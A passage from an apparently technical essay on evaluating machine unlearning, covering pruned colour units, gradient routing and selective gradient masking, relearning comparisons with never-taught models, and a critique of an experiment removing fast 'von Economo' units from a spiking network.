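The vector v is 1 for the first unit and 0 for the others, so the penalty is zero when a red input activates only the first unit. About 83 labelled examples among 96,064 were enough.

A network trained to attract red to one unit can still represent other colours there, so some networks had two further penalties, max(0, z · v) and z₁², which pushed all colours away from the first unit. Training emphasised this repulsion early on, to clear the unit, and the attraction of red later. Fraser and Wielopolski then removed the unit by setting its input weights, bias and output weights to zero. The table gives the resulting rise in mean squared error, with each colour channel ranging from 0 to 1.

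| Training | Red | Cyan | Lime | Purple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction only | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Attraction and repulsion | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Replacing red with a random colour would give an average error of 1/3, so both networks had lost red completely. With attraction only, the network also lost cyan, probably because cyan is opposite red on the colour wheel and lay at the negative end of the same unit. Someone who checked only red would have concluded that the unit was a pure "red neuron". The results are for the most selective suitable network of each type, chosen from 60 training runs, so a typical network might give less clear-cut results.

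These networks would suit a recovery experiment. The removed unit's weights are all zero, so plain gradient descent cannot restore it, and any recovery of red must come from the other units. The experimenter could compare the pruned network's recovery with how a network trained from the start without red and without the first unit learns red. If the two learning curves matched, the test would have correctly shown that the rest of the pruned network contained no information about red. If the pruned network learned red faster, either its other units already contained some information about red or its training on other colours had helped.

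The size of the network would also matter. Colours vary in three independent ways, and scaling z to a fixed length removes one degree of freedom. A five-unit network would therefore have three degrees of freedom left after losing a unit, which is just enough. A four-unit network would have only two, and no continuous code with two degrees of freedom can represent every colour distinctly. That network would fail to recover fully even if red had been an ordinary colour in an ordinary unit, which is the simplest form of the capacity objection.

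Larger models need a different method, because nobody can write down in advance where each input should fall. Cloud and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, instead control which weights each training example may change. In its simplest form, the update for an example x is:

w → w − η m(x) ⊙ ∇L(x)

The mask m(x) has a 1 for each weight that example x may change and a 0 for the rest. If examples of a concept can change only a designated group of weights, most of the knowledge of that concept should end up there. Knowledge from unlabelled examples can also end up there. Once the designated weights handle the concept well, unlabelled examples of it produce little error, so the other weights learn little about it. To remove the concept, the experimenter deletes the designated weights.

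Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested a variant called selective gradient masking. They removed one language from models trained on synthetic text in two languages, and biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia. When fine-tuned on biology, the Wikipedia model took seven times as many steps to return to the ordinary level as a model unlearned with RMU, the activation-disrupting method in Deeb and Roger's tests.

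The ratio of seven compares two removal methods and does not show that the better one removed everything. Testing that requires a comparison with a model trained on text without any biology. A model trained on filtered Wikipedia only approximates this, because it may learn some biology from articles that the filter missed. Shilov and colleagues found that when some labels were wrong, selective gradient masking gave a better trade-off than filtering between removing the unwanted knowledge and keeping the rest. The filtered model's relearning time may therefore underestimate how long it would take to learn biology from scratch.

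### Removal at different stages of training

A network may rely on some neurons only because they were there while it learned. We can test this by comparing a network that has them removed after training with one trained without them from the start. If the second network learns the task equally well, the task does not need those neurons, even if a network trained with them relies on them heavily.

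*Von Economo neurons enable reliable social skill acquisition* (Keskin, 2026) made this comparison in a network whose units emit brief pulses, as brain cells do. Von Economo neurons are large, fast cells that people lose early in one form of dementia. The model has 2,000 ordinary units that feed signals back to one another and 40 fast units that carry signals straight from input to output. Its task is to tell high-activity input from low-activity input. The fast units are a cell type defined by their wiring, not concept neurons.

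In one experiment, Keskin removed the fast units at different epochs, held their weights at zero and continued training to epoch 50. A run succeeded if its accuracy reached 80%.

| Epoch of removal | Failed runs |
|---|---|
| 0 (absent from the start) | 0 of 13 |
| 5 | 2 of 13 |
| 10 | 1 of 12 |
| 25 | 1 of 12 |
| 50 (no effective removal) | 0 of 12 |

Keskin's explanation is that the ordinary units adapt to the fast ones during early training and then cannot work without them. The results from one starting point fit this well. The network reached 99.5% accuracy without the fast units, but only 53.0% when it lost them at epoch 5. It succeeded again when it lost them at epoch 10 or later.

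The sample is too small to establish the pattern. If the time of removal made no difference, two failures among these 26 runs would both fall in the epoch-5 group about a quarter of the time. The two later failures came from the same starting point, which reached only 86.4% even with the fast units in place throughout.

Keskin's measure of success, each run's best accuracy at any epoch, also causes problems. The failed runs whose scores Keskin gives never rose much above chance (50%), so the removal did not destroy a skill they had already shown, though it may have interrupted learning before it showed in their accuracy. A network that passed 80% before losing its fast units would count as a success even if its accuracy then collapsed, which makes failures after late removal harder to detect.

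Another of Keskin's experiments conflicts with the result of 0 failures in 13. Of 50 networks built without the fast units, 15 failed to learn, compared with one of 50 built with them. At a 30% failure rate, 13 successes in a row would happen about 1% of the time. However, the 30% rate is doubtful, because only two of the first 25 networks seem to have failed, which would mean that 13 of the other 25 did. That split is very uneven for runs that should differ only in their random starting weights.

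A third experiment gives clearer evidence. Keskin trained 20 networks with the fast units, then removed these units without retraining. Accuracy stayed the same in 16 networks, fell slightly in three, and fell from 98.9% to 62.0% in one. That last network relied heavily on its fast units even though the task did not require them, since networks that learned without them averaged 98.6%. Because Keskin did not retrain it, the result doesn't show how quickly the network could have lost that reliance.

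The equivalent experiment for place names would be to switch off the same neurons in DistilBERT before fine-tuning, then train it on the task as usual. If this model learned the task as well as the intact one, the collapse after pruning showed only how the original fine-tuning happened to use those neurons.

### Cost and realism

Training a never-taught model is practical for small networks. In the relearning-delay experiments, it meant training a ResNet-50 for 400 epochs, compared with 100 for most of the unlearning methods. For a large language model, it would mean repeating most of the original training on filtered text for each concept. The Stable Diffusion experiments had no model that had never learned nudity, so we cannot tell whether any of their delays, which ranged from 506.5 to 538.0, is long.

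It takes less compute to fine-tune an existing model on something new and keep a copy from before the fine-tuning, as Deeb and Roger effectively did with invented birthdays. The earlier copy serves as the never-taught model, though results for fine-tuned facts may not apply to knowledge from the original training. A smaller never-taught model could also be a substitute, although larger models may learn the concept from fewer examples.

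Models with confined concepts have a different weakness, since ordinary training may rarely produce anything like them. Vahedifar and colleagues scored every weight twice, by how strongly it affected the error on the data to keep and on the data to delete. Only 0.06% of weights mattered mainly for the data to delete. Most other weights that mattered for that data also mattered for the data to keep. The exact figure means little, because the cutoffs are fixed percentiles, chosen partly to keep the groups about the same size in every network. The figure was indeed the same on all three datasets.

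The overlap mattered when Vahedifar and colleagues deleted a subclass, a narrow category within a broader class that the model had to keep. On CIFAR-100, their two models still classified 50.0% and 74.3% of the deleted subclass correctly, whereas models never taught the subclass scored about 24%. The researchers attribute this to the subclass sharing nearly all its important weights with its parent class. Place names may overlap in the same way with the names of people and organisations. A recovery test that is accurate for a colour confined to one unit could therefore still give the wrong answer for a concept that shares its neurons with closely related concepts.
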